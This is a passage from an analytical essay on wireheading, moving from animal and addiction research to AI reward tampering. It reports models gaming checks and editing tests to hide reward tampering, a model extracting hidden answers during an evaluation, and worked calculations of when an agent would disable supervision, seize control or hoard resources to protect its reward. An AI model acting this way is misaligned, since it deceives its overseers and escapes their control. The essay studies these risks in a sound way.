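Nothing in the model represents pleasure. Redish states that $\delta$ "is not equivalent to pleasure", and that value is closer to *wanting* than to *liking*, a distinction he takes from the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge. Liking is the pleasure of having something. Wanting is the pull that a thing, or a cue for it, exerts on attention and action. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly different processes in the brain. The rats that ate more under hypothalamic stimulation without seeming to enjoy the food wanted it more but did not like it more. Berridge and Robinson (1998) also found liking without wanting in rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant regions. These rats would not eat unless someone fed them, yet their faces showed the usual reactions to a sweet taste.

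The popular picture of the wirehead as blissfully happy is usually based on how hard the animal or person works for the stimulation, which is evidence of wanting but not necessarily of pleasure. In the example above, after 100 trials an animal would work for the drug as if it were worth 5.48 while receiving a reward of 1, and it might not feel even that reward as pleasure. An electrode that increased only wanting would not produce the constantly happy wirehead of *Wireheading Done Right*, but it could still give an animal complete control of its own reward signal. B-19's reports of pleasure suggest that wireheads are not necessarily miserable either.

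People can also want a drug that they judge to be bad for them. Keramati and Gutkin (2012), in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, cite experiments in which addicted people sought drugs more than the value they reported would justify. To explain this, they propose that the brain learns values at several levels, from simple habits to abstract judgements, and that a drug can inflate the value of a habit while the person's considered opinion of the drug stays low.

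However, strong wanting does not determine what a person will do. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that people can do little to change the workings of their dopamine system directly, but argue that people still have some control over how it affects their actions. They compare this to perception, where a person who can't stop seeing an optical illusion can still choose not to act on it.

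### Reward as the meeting of a need

In the equations so far, a drop of juice is worth 1 however many drops came before it. Real animals get full. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, account for this by defining reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit. The body keeps certain quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, near a target level called a *setpoint*. If $h^*$ is the setpoint and an event moves the actual level from $h$ to $h'$, then in the simplest version of the theory the reward is

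$$r = |h^* - h| - |h^* - h'|.$$

Suppose the setpoint is 100, a hungry animal is at 70, and each meal adds 20. The first meal takes it to 90, which cuts the gap from 30 to 10, so the reward is 20. The second takes it to 110, which is still 10 from the setpoint, so the reward is 0. A third meal would widen the gap to 30, so its reward would be $-20$. The animal will stop eating even if food is unlimited and free, because the reward depends on its own state as well as on the food. Keramati and Gutkin proved, within their framework, that an animal that seeks reward defined in this way also keeps its body stable.

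Some of the dopamine evidence fits this idea. Dudhabhate and Costa mention an experiment in which reducing an animal's desire for a particular food immediately weakened its dopamine response to that food. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt, which is most attractive to an animal that lacks it.

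*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) explains how cocaine could defeat a system with built-in satiation. The paper proposes that the brain also regulates an internal quantity that cocaine raises, probably the activity of certain dopamine-sensitive cells in the nucleus accumbens. A dose brings this quantity up to its setpoint, which counts as reward even though the dose supplies nothing the animal's body lacks. Each dose also raises the setpoint slightly, and the setpoint falls slowly during abstinence.

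Suppose the setpoint starts at 40, the level without cocaine is 0, and each dose adds 20. Two doses fill the gap, and the rat then waits until the level has dropped before taking another. If months of use raise the setpoint to 80, the rat still reaches satiation in any one session, but it needs four doses to get there. It also has to take doses about twice as often to stay there, because the body clears cocaine faster when there is more of it.

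This could explain why rats with six hours of access a day took more and more cocaine while rats with one hour did not. In simulations by Keramati and colleagues, the setpoint recovers from one hour of use during the 23 hours without cocaine, but 18 hours is too short for it to recover from six. The dividing line in their model is about three hours of access a day.

They also tested two less obvious predictions. The first was that a rat with a higher setpoint should start working for cocaine at a smaller dose and reach a higher maximum rate of use, and earlier data from 17 rats showed that relationship. The second was about a sudden cut in dose. The theory implies that a rat lets its level fall some way below the setpoint before taking a full dose, so a weak dose should leave it short and set off a rapid burst of responses. To test this, they let 21 rats take cocaine for an hour, then cut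 the dose to an eighth without any signal. The rats responded faster just after the change than later. Earlier theories, in which a rat takes a dose as soon as its level drops below the setpoint, predict no such burst.

Keramati and colleagues use the even spacing of doses to argue against theories that treat addiction as habit, and they count Redish's theory as one of these. A rat acting from habit would keep pressing after it had taken enough, then stay away long after it needed more. The even spacing is good evidence that rats take account of their present state, though habits could still matter at other stages of addiction.

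The theory's main weakness is that researchers can't yet measure the deficit except by how much cocaine the animal takes. A rat that has never had cocaine must already have a deficit, or its first dose would be worth nothing. Keramati and colleagues suggest that barren laboratory cages create one, and they intend their theory to explain vulnerable individuals, not the resilient majority. This is plausible, but until someone measures the deficit independently, a theorist can explain almost any difference between animals by giving them different setpoints.

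The drug disrupts different parts of the system in the two models. In Redish's model, it corrupts the learning signal but leaves the reward itself unchanged. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, it first raises the level that the system monitors, which is like tampering with the inputs, and then moves the setpoint, which is like tampering with the rule.

### What carries over to an artificial learner

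An artificial learner can use the same prediction-error equation, and programs trained with it have played backgammon and chess at master level. Such a learner can also learn a high value for tampering. Suppose the cleaning robot receives 1 for every clean image, sees clean images 60 per cent of the time while it works, and has a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. A steady reward of $r$ per step has a value of $r/(1-\gamma)$, so working is worth 60 and sitting with tape over the lens is worth 100. If the robot has tried both and acts on these values, it will choose the tape.

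The tape really does deliver more reward, and the robot has estimated the amount correctly, so the value stops at 100 instead of running away as it does in Redish's model. If the robot wrote a reward of 1,000 into its own memory, the value would likewise rise to match, and the error would then fall to zero. To copy Redish's drug, the robot would have to interfere with the calculation of $\delta$ itself, for example by altering the code that subtracts $V(s)$. A machine with access to its own training program might do that, but receiving a lot of reward would not have the same effect. The machine's problem is therefore closer to learning accurately about a bad measure than to a fault in the learning process.

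A robot does not become satiated unless its designer builds satiation in. Under an ordinary reward function, the thousandth clean image is worth as much as the first, so the robot never has enough. In this respect it is less protected than a rat at a food bowl, which eventually gets full. But the robot also has no setpoint for a drug to raise, so it does not need a larger reward each week to stay at the same level. The equations also imply nothing about liking. The robot's $r$, $V$ and $\delta$ are numbers used in learning, and a very large $V$ is no evidence that it enjoys anything.

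A rat also keeps learning all its life, whereas many artificial systems stop learning when their training ends. Tampering after that point does not change the values such a system has learned. If the system never tampered during training, it would then have a motive to tamper only if it had come to want reward itself and could work out that tampering would provide it.

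## Whether an artificial agent would take over its own reward

The usual argument that an artificial agent would wirehead rests on four premises:

- The agent chooses whatever it predicts will bring it the most reward.
- It understands what produces its reward.
- It can reach and alter that process.
- Tampering brings more reward than doing the task.

An agent will tamper with its reward if it chooses actions by predicted reward, understands the process that produces the reward, can reach that process, and would get more reward by tampering. For example, a cleaning robot that meets these conditions and predicts a reward of 60 for working and 100 for taping over its lens will tape the lens. Whether an agent can reach the process and whether tampering pays depend largely on its surroundings, which designers can partly control. Whether it understands the process depends on its capability. Most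 of the disagreement is about whether agents trained with reward choose their actions by predicted reward.

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, popularized the argument on Twitter in 2018. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, holds that a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. The name is a joke, and the claim has no proof. Bach assumes that the AI wants reward. His claim also suggests that the AI would end up idle and harmless, which contradicts more careful versions of the argument.

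### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined an agent that can rewrite whatever reaches its senses. Between the agent and the world sits a *delusion box*, a device that runs any program the agent gives it. If the world sends out an observation $o^e_t$ at time $t$, and the agent has chosen the program $d_t$, then the agent observes

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

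At first the program passes everything through unchanged. For the cleaning robot, the box would be like a screen that could show any picture the robot chose, placed in front of its camera.

Ring and Orseau asked what four variants of AIXI would do with the box. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it exactly, but it shows what an ideal agent would do. The variants differ mainly in what they count as utility.

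The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of what it observes. It can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, and only doubt about whether the box exists could hold it back. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ its average reward if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau argue that using the box is worth more than $P$, and that leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

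$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.6 will use the box by the time it is 71 per cent sure that the box exists. An agent that averages 0.95 may wait until it is 95 per cent sure, because it has less to gain from the box. These figures are upper limits because the calculation assumes that, without a box, the agent would earn a perfect reward by working and nothing by trying to cheat. A real agent would probably switch sooner.

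The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It also uses the box, because its utility function checks only what it has observed. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten steps, but three faked observations would satisfy the check. Faking it is worth 1/8 if the box exists, and actually reaching the goal is worth 1/1,024, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks the box has only a 1 in 100 chance of existing. The *prediction-seeking agent*, which gets utility for correctly guessing its next observation, programs the box to produce a sequence so regular that the agent never guesses wrong.

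Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* keeps observing the world. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and the output of a program it wrote itself gives it no information about what lies outside the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. However, it would clean a floor only to gain information. Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), also objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is too specialised, and proposes defining an agent's utility over its model of the world instead.

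The comparison with drug users is weakest for the reinforcement-learning agent, even though people usually apply it to that agent. As Ring and Orseau point out, this agent needs to fake only its reward. It can still receive accurate information about everything else, and it reasons as well as before. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world with an invented one, which is closer to what a drug does to a person.

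A wireheaded agent still has a use for clear senses if something can threaten it. Ring and Orseau extend the set-up to let the environment rewrite the agent's own code. In a simplified case, they argue that the best behaviour for a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The box guarantees full reward for as long as the agent can use it, so the agent's only remaining goal is to survive. The idle agent Bach describes would therefore have to act whenever someone threatened to switch it off.

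Hibbard notes that these arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. A more important limitation is that Ring and Orseau define the reinforcement-learning agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected reward. Their result is good evidence about what such an agent would do if it had access to its own inputs, but it can't show that training produces such an agent.

### How an agent could learn where its reward comes from

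Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask why an agent would come to think of its reward as a signal it could seize, when its designers meant the signal to stand for something else. Cohen and Hutter summarise the answer in The Conversation with a thought experiment. A magic box accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The box solves the problem of measuring what the designers want, leaving only the problem of getting that measurement to the agent.

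After a while, the agent has two explanations of its past rewards. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen calls these the *distal* and *proximal* models, because the box is further from the agent's computations than the camera. Both models fit the past equally well, since the camera has always seen what the box displayed. The agent can test them by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the paper shows 1, and the agent gets a reward of 1, the distal model is wrong. The agent will then try to control what the camera sees.

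Whether the test is worth making depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a 10 per cent chance of being true and must give up one step's reward of 0.6 to make the test. If the proximal model is true, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 at every later step. If 1,000 steps remain, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40, which is far more than the 0.6 it gives up. If only four steps remain, the expected gain is 0.16, so the agent should skip the test.

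The full argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen goes through them and admits exceptions to most in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does | An agent that plays only chess and simply tries to win |
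| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly | A deliberately pessimistic agent, such as one Cohen has designed |
| It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal model | An agent that has never encountered anything but chessboards |
| It can test the two models cheaply | A short-sighted agent, or one that has stopped learning |
| It can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, if it has enough possible actions | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends |
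| It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that is winnable | An agent not much cleverer than the people opposing it |

A simple world, such as a chess game, can keep an agent from trying to take over its reward. "The world is a board, and reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than "the world is the Earth, and somewhere on it a computer simulates a chess game and stores the result in a memory cell". An agent that prefers simple theories would never seriously consider the second. But an agent that repairs computers or manages a warehouse has to model cameras, wires and people anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Cohen therefore expects the protection to disappear in the jobs where AI would be most valuable.

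In the Hear This Idea interview, a host suggests teaching the agent the difference by putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the message has to reach the agent through another signal, such as a button. A slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button, then fits all the evidence. He allows that enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and says he would like people to find out whether that could work.

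The magic box example is a convincing argument that good measurement alone would not prevent tampering. However, the argument depends on the assumption about hypotheses more than it seems to. A capable agent may well form a theory about where its reward comes from, but it must also want reward to act on that theory. Cohen's critics disagree with him about whether forming the theory would lead the agent to act on it.

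### Whether tampering pays

An agent that wants reward and knows how to tamper still has to consider what happens next. Suppose that once the cleaning robot has taped its lens, there is a chance $c$ at each step that its owner notices and switches it off for good. With the same discount factor of 0.99 as before, the tape is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99(1-c)}.$$

If $c$ is 0, this gives the original 100. If $c$ is 0.01, it gives about 50, which is less than the 60 the robot can expect from working, so a 1 per cent risk per step is enough to deter it. A short-sighted robot is much harder to deter. With a discount factor of 0.5, working is worth 1.2, and the tape remains the better choice until the risk of being switched off reaches two thirds at every step. Short-sightedness makes an agent less likely to look for a shortcut, but also less deterred by the consequences if it already knows of one.

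Supervision deters a far-sighted agent only as long as the agent can't disable it. Cohen says in the interview that merely hacking a memory cell would be a poor plan, because people would notice and shut the agent down. The agent would do better to make sure first, if it can, that nobody can interfere. It could then spend any amount of energy on making its reward slightly safer, for example by raising the probability of full reward from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent with a defence against comets. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne use this argument to explain how tampering as simple as putting a piece of paper in front of a camera could lead to a catastrophe for humanity.

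The Lebowski theorem suggests the opposite conclusion, though both arguments start from an agent that wants only reward. They differ in how far into the future they assume the agent cares about reward. An agent that cares only about today's reward has little to do after the hack, whereas one that cares about reward forever has to keep protecting it. The definition of wireheading implies neither, so it isn't safe to predict in general that a wireheading agent would sit idle or that it would seize the planet.

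Cohen thinks we are unlikely to avoid the danger by luck. He gives only a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the six assumptions would fail in every dangerously advanced agent built by developers who weren't trying to break an assumption, and he describes this forecast as biased towards optimism. It is a personal estimate, and its value depends on whether advanced agents will pursue reward.

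### Whether training makes an agent want reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, denied in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that artificial agents would take over their own reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would have to prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Turner argues that training does not generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it, and those may be tendencies to seek pizza rather than reward.

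A learner can miss a reward altogether. Suppose it can either sweep the floor, which earns 1, or pull a lever, which earns 100. As in the juice example, its estimate of what each action is worth starts at 0, and its learning rate is 0.1. By chance it sweeps first, and the estimate for sweeping rises to 0.1. If it always picks the action with the higher estimate, it will sweep forever. The estimate for sweeping will approach 1, while the estimate for the lever will stay at 0 because the learner never receives the lever's reward. One pull would have raised that estimate to 10, and the learner would have pulled the lever from then on.

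Designers usually make learners try random actions occasionally, which weakens the example. A learner that pulls the lever at random on one trial in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of pulling it within 100 trials, and is almost certain to do so within 1,000. But tampering often takes several steps that earn nothing by themselves. If it took six particular actions in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 100, random behaviour would produce the sequence once in a trillion attempts. A robot is therefore very unlikely to rewrite its reward program by accident, though it could easily get tape over its lens that way.

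Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain might behave, gives a similar explanation for why people who understand what heroin does may still not want it. On his account, a person can believe that an action would be rewarding without desiring it, because the desire forms only after the reward has arrived and affected the brain. But people may instead refuse heroin because it is dangerous, illegal and expensive, which are good reasons even for a person who cares only about her own long-term pleasure.

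Cohen instead argues that people are poor evidence about machines because reward is not the only source of human goals. Much of what people want is innate. They feel attracted to other people before they have had any sexual experience, and most find it pointless to chew food and spit it out once they are full, though the taste is the same. In Cohen's view, human behaviour would support Turner's argument only if the brain learned all its goals by reinforcement, which it doesn't. This is a fair criticism of the human analogy, but the lever example doesn't depend on that analogy and remains a problem for anyone who thinks that reinforcement learning produces a desire for reward by definition.

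Turner's objection does not cover an agent that has a good world model and ranks its plans by predicted reward. Such an agent does not have to try the lever to learn what it does. It can read the manual or look at the wiring, predict that pulling the lever would put 100 into its reward register, and pull it the first time it has the chance. A note Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting", which means methods that adjust an agent's tendencies directly after each reward and do not plan with a world model. PPO, a common method for training language models, is one of them.

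The reply is right about planners that rank plans by predicted reward, and people do build some that way. But a world model predicts more than reward. The same robot can predict that sweeping will bring a reward of 1 and a clean floor, and that the lever will bring a reward of 100 and a dirty floor. If it ranks plans by the state of the floor, it will leave the lever alone even though it predicts the lever's reward correctly. So an agent with a world model doesn't have to stumble on the lever to learn about it, but what the agent will pursue is still an open question. The same question is open for a language model trained with PPO, which may have learned to plan in some way even though PPO itself does no planning.

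Cohen's best argument that training would produce an agent that pursues reward is about unfamiliar tasks. An agent that has to play one new video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, can't know in advance what counts as success, so it has to watch the score, form theories about what raises it, and act on them. Cohen argues that any agent that does well under these conditions is deliberately pursuing reward. Having found that this works in new situations, it would presumably do the same elsewhere. He finds it hard to believe that an agent could become extraordinarily good at getting reward in general without trying to.

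The argument shows that such an agent must use reward as information, which it could do without wanting the reward itself. A game player, for example, could use the score to work out what the game is about and have no interest in raising it by editing the display. An agent like this behaves the same as one that wants reward until there is a chance to get reward without doing the task well. Training favours the reward-seeking agent if it includes such chances and rewards the agent for taking them, but not if it includes none or penalises every attempt. Whether real agents become reward-seekers therefore depends on how often cheating succeeds during their training, which researchers can measure.

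### Cheating by language models

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied this progression in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game. The early tasks rewarded flattery, such as agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one let the model edit a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then tested the model in a new situation, where it could edit what appeared to be the code that calculated its own reward. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model without the special training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials.

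The experiment is good evidence that a habit of gaming can spread from mild cases to reward tampering that the model had never practised. However, the tampering was very rare, and the researchers had arranged the training to encourage gaming. It is also unclear why the model tampered in those 45 trials. It had already learned that editing a file can be a quick way to satisfy a check, and it may have applied the same trick to another file.

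By 2026, models were cheating without any such arrangement. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before OpenAI released it as its flagship model. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. By this definition, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a set of hidden tests contained.

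The cheating was frequent enough to spoil METR's estimate of Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but the findings were still unfavorable to the company. OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, as quoted by R&D World.

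METR's report is most relevant to the premises about understanding and access. Sol could work out how a test would judge its answers and could access material its testers had tried to hide. In the terms used so far, this is mostly reward hacking, because reading a hidden answer doesn't change the scoring process. The report provides much less evidence about motive, since METR was testing what Sol could do and doesn't claim that Sol wants reward. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which would be odd if a fixed desire for reward fully explained the cheating.

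At least three motives could lead a coding model to copy a hidden answer. It may have picked up a habit in training of looking for the answer whenever a test is difficult. Its goal may be to pass the test, or to get reward by passing it. Sol was not being trained during the evaluation, so cheating earned it no reward in the strict sense. It could still be a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker might be unable to tell an evaluation from training, or might always act as if it were in training just in case.

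### Reward-seekers and their relatives

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking includes habits such as hard-coding the expected answer to a faulty test. A "reward-seeker" is a model whose goal is high reward itself or something very close to it, such as a high score from the model that judges its work. The essay reports signs of variants of reward-seeking in some current models, but says it is far from certain that models driven by such motives will arise.

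Its main argument is that reward is only one of several things that training might teach a model to want. Training keeps whatever tendencies score well, so it could favour any simple goal that reliably leads to high scores. Redwood calls models with such goals *fitness-seekers*, by analogy with natural selection. A fitness-seeker might want the highest reward for the whole *episode*, the stretch of behaviour that a single reward covers. It might care only about how strongly training reinforces its present action. Or it might want to be the model that its developers choose to deploy. Redwood calls this last kind an *influence-seeker*.

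These motives lead to different behaviour when a model gets the chance to wirehead. Suppose a model finds a bug that lets it overwrite its training reward, while the tests still fail and the recorded score stays low. A model with a habit of passing tests has no reason to use the bug. A pure reward-seeker would use it at once. An influence-seeker probably would not use it, because its developers would see the low score and might replace the model.

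Redwood proposes finding reward-seekers with "honest tests", in which developers would truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in a sealed environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition, and would be much better evidence of wanting reward than any amount of ordinary cheating. One serious weakness is that the model may not believe the offer. A reward-seeker that expects its developers to interrupt the test and penalise it would behave well, just as a model with no interest in reward would.

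Reward-seekers that care only about the current episode should be fairly easy to notice at first, because they have little reason to care what happens to them afterwards. A developer who finds one will probably retrain it, since a model that collects reward without working is useless as a product, so open wireheading should be uncommon among deployed models. Redwood warns, however, that retraining could teach the model to distrust tests for wireheading, or could replace the reward-seeker with an influence-seeker. An influence-seeker would turn down any amount of free reward if accepting it might make it lose its position, so it would pass these tests without sharing its developers' aims.

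## What changes when resources are abundant

Much of what keeps animals, people and machines from wireheading depends on scarcity, so abundance could weaken these restraints. For example, one reason to retrain a model that collects reward without working is that it costs money to run. If running it cost nothing, its developers would have less reason to retrain it.

### How scarcity restrains wireheading

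Scarcity discourages wireheading in two ways. An agent has to work for its reward, or at least for what it needs to stay alive to receive it, and an agent that stops working loses out to agents that carry on. A wild rat that did nothing but stimulate its own brain would soon starve, and its neighbours would eat the food it left and raise more young.

The earlier calculation for the cleaning robot, in which working was worth 60 and taping over the lens was worth 100, assumed free electricity. Suppose instead that the owner recharges the robot only when the floor is clean, and that a full battery lasts 20 steps. A robot that tapes its lens and leaves the tape on collects a reward of 1 for 20 steps and then stops. With the same discount factor of 0.99, this is worth

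$$1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{19} = \frac{1-0.99^{20}}{1-0.99} \approx 18.2,$$

so the robot does better to clean. With a battery that lasts 92 steps, the tape is worth slightly more than 60, and the robot chooses it. The supply therefore doesn't have to be unlimited to remove the restraint. It only has to cover most of the future that the robot cares about.

A cleverer robot would take the tape off now and then to earn another charge. If one step of cleaning earns enough electricity for two steps, it has to clean half the time. If one step earns enough for 100, it can spend 99 per cent of its time with the tape on. Scarcity makes such a robot work only enough to keep itself running, so it works less when electricity is easier to earn.

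Abundance has a less certain effect on competition. An idle agent survives only if nobody takes what it needs. A person with a guaranteed income can stop working without starving, but only while the state keeps paying, and an idle robot lasts only until its owner notices and objects. If agents still compete for control of the resources, those that keep working may end up with all of them, even when resources are abundant.

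In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy argues that abundance would weaken the moral case against wireheading in people. He compares wireheading to counterfeiting money and cheating in exams, because in each case someone takes a reward without doing the productive work that normally earns it, and usually harms other people as well. Society therefore has an economic reason to object. But if intelligent machines could supply essentially unlimited wealth, in his view, people who chose a life of artificial pleasure would no longer be a drain on society, and others would judge them less harshly.

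That seems right about the economic objection, but wealth does not answer other objections. Yampolskiy quotes the complaint that a civilization of wireheads would have no art, love or scientific discovery. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus neglected her family, who would still have lacked her attention if they had been rich.

His point also does not carry over to machines. The owner bought the cleaning robot to get a clean floor, and free electricity doesn't make the floor cleaner. Cheap robots wouldn't solve the problem either. An owner who could afford ten might put up with nine idle ones, but ten robots of the same design will probably all discover the tape.

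### Whether free pleasure could bring down a civilization

Yampolskiy's argument assumes that the rich society stays rich. Alexey Turchin and a co-author doubt this in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*. They argue that technology is making stimulation of the brain's reward system stronger, cheaper and easier to get. Some methods could spread as knowledge alone, which would defeat any attempt to control the supply. In 2015, for example, researchers created a yeast that makes the opioid hydrocodone, and people might one day brew such drugs at home. Mass unemployment and a basic income would feed what they call "the industry of pleasures". If enough people stopped working, having children and looking after their health, the population would shrink. Turchin considers it very unlikely that wireheading alone would directly cause human extinction, but thinks it could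 contribute to a collapse that eventually led to it.

The essay's weakest step is its inference that easy access would lead to mass withdrawal. To support its claim that wireheading is not self-limiting, it cites Olds and Milner's 1954 paper for rats that pressed a lever for cocaine until they starved, but the reward in that paper was electric current. In experiments that let rats choose between cocaine and sweet water, most preferred the water. A basic income would pay for good alternatives as well as drugs, and the essay's case that people would choose the drugs is mostly conjecture.

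Turchin also concedes that societies have generally coped with addictions, because these either spread slowly or affected few people. He reports that alcoholism in Russia is declining as people find alternatives such as social networks and games. Wireheading is also still difficult, because implanting electrodes deep in the brain costs $30,000 to $50,000 and devices worn outside the skull are not precise enough to target the reward system. But he worries that new methods will arrive too quickly for societies to adapt. This is the most persuasive part of his argument, because abundance would remove obstacles like high prices and clumsy technology.

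Selection would also limit the damage. The essay suggests that species capable of self-stimulation may have died out, leaving wild animals safe from it. Suppose that 90 people in every 100 succumb to a new drug and that their numbers halve with each generation, while the other 10 resist it and replace themselves. After five generations, the susceptible group has shrunk to about 3, alongside the 10 who resist. A loss of 87 per cent would be a catastrophe, but the population would be close to levelling off. The example assumes that children inherit or learn their parents' resistance, and that nobody invents a drug that overcomes it.

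### Inert or acquisitive

Yampolskiy reports two predictions about a machine that can get its reward without effort. Bach's theorem suggests that it would sit idle, while Cohen expects it to keep gathering resources. Yampolskiy notes that if such machines lost all drive to do anything useful, nobody would have a reason to pay for them. A machine that kept gathering resources might turn more and more matter into memory to store a larger reward, or kill people to make sure they could not interfere with the reward signal.

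Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, seems to support the prediction of idleness. It could change its own rules and goals to make discoveries. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often found it, in his word, "dead" the next morning. It had changed its rules to value avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing.

However, Eurisko happened to adopt a goal that it could satisfy completely by doing nothing, whereas an agent that wants a reward at every step has to keep existing to receive it. Eurisko also did not foresee that Lenat would come back in the morning and could switch it off or rewrite it, but an agent with a good world model would. Another of Eurisko's rules searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so it earned credit for other rules' successes.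 This rule did very little to earn its reward, but it benefited from the rest of the program continuing to work.

For an agent that does foresee threats, a calculation shows how strongly the choice depends on its concern for later rewards. Suppose it has hacked its reward, which is now 1 at every step, the highest possible value. Let $p$ be the chance at each step that the agent survives to the next with its reward intact. The first reward is certain, the second arrives with probability $p$, the third with probability $p^2$, and so on. The expected total is

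$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.99, the agent can expect a total reward of 100, and if $p$ is 0.999, it can expect 1,000. The agent can therefore gain 900 by becoming safer, even though it can't get more reward per step. Cohen and his co-authors describe this kind of agent defending its reward against comets.

Now suppose that each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The total becomes $1/(1-\gamma p)$, which is about 9.2 when $p$ is 0.99 and about 9.9 when $p$ is 0.999. Perfect safety would raise it only to 10, so further protection is worth less to this agent than one step's reward.

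To compare what different agents would pay for safety, suppose that building a defence takes $k$ steps, during which the agent gets no reward and faces the old level of risk. If the defence raises the survival chance from $p$ to $p'$, it is worth building when

$$\frac{(\gamma p)^k}{1-\gamma p'} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma p}.$$

The table gives the largest whole number of steps each agent would go without reward to cut the remaining risk to a tenth.

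| Weight of each step relative to the one before ($\gamma$) | Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 | From 0.999 to 0.9999 | From 0.9999 to 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 2,301 | 23,024 |
| 0.99 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The least patient agent has enough resources from the start. The moderately patient one builds two defences, if they are quick enough, and then stops. The agent that gives all steps equal weight never has enough, even in a world with plenty for everyone else. The safer it is, the more resources it will give up for the next improvement, because it has a longer future to protect.

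Patience also makes an agent more willing to gamble. Suppose it could try to seize control of its surroundings. Success would immediately raise $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999, and failure would end the agent. An agent that weighs all steps equally would try if its chance of success were above 10 per cent, because success would raise its expected number of steps from 100 to 1,000. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would need a chance of about 93 per cent.

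These results depend on two assumptions. One is that gathering resources makes the agent itself more secure. If doing so would alarm people who could still switch the agent off, a patient agent would wait until it could resist them. In the meantime, an observer might mistake it for an inert agent.

The other assumption is that reward has a ceiling. A memory of $n$ bits can store a number as large as $2^n - 1$, so each extra bit roughly doubles the largest possible reward. If the least patient agent uses a step to add a bit, the delay and the risk multiply the value of its future by 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, but the extra bit multiplies it by about 2, so adding another bit is always better than stopping to collect. Without a ceiling, even a very impatient agent would keep gathering material for memory, and free reward would not make any agent of this kind inert.

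### An experiment with "AI drugs"

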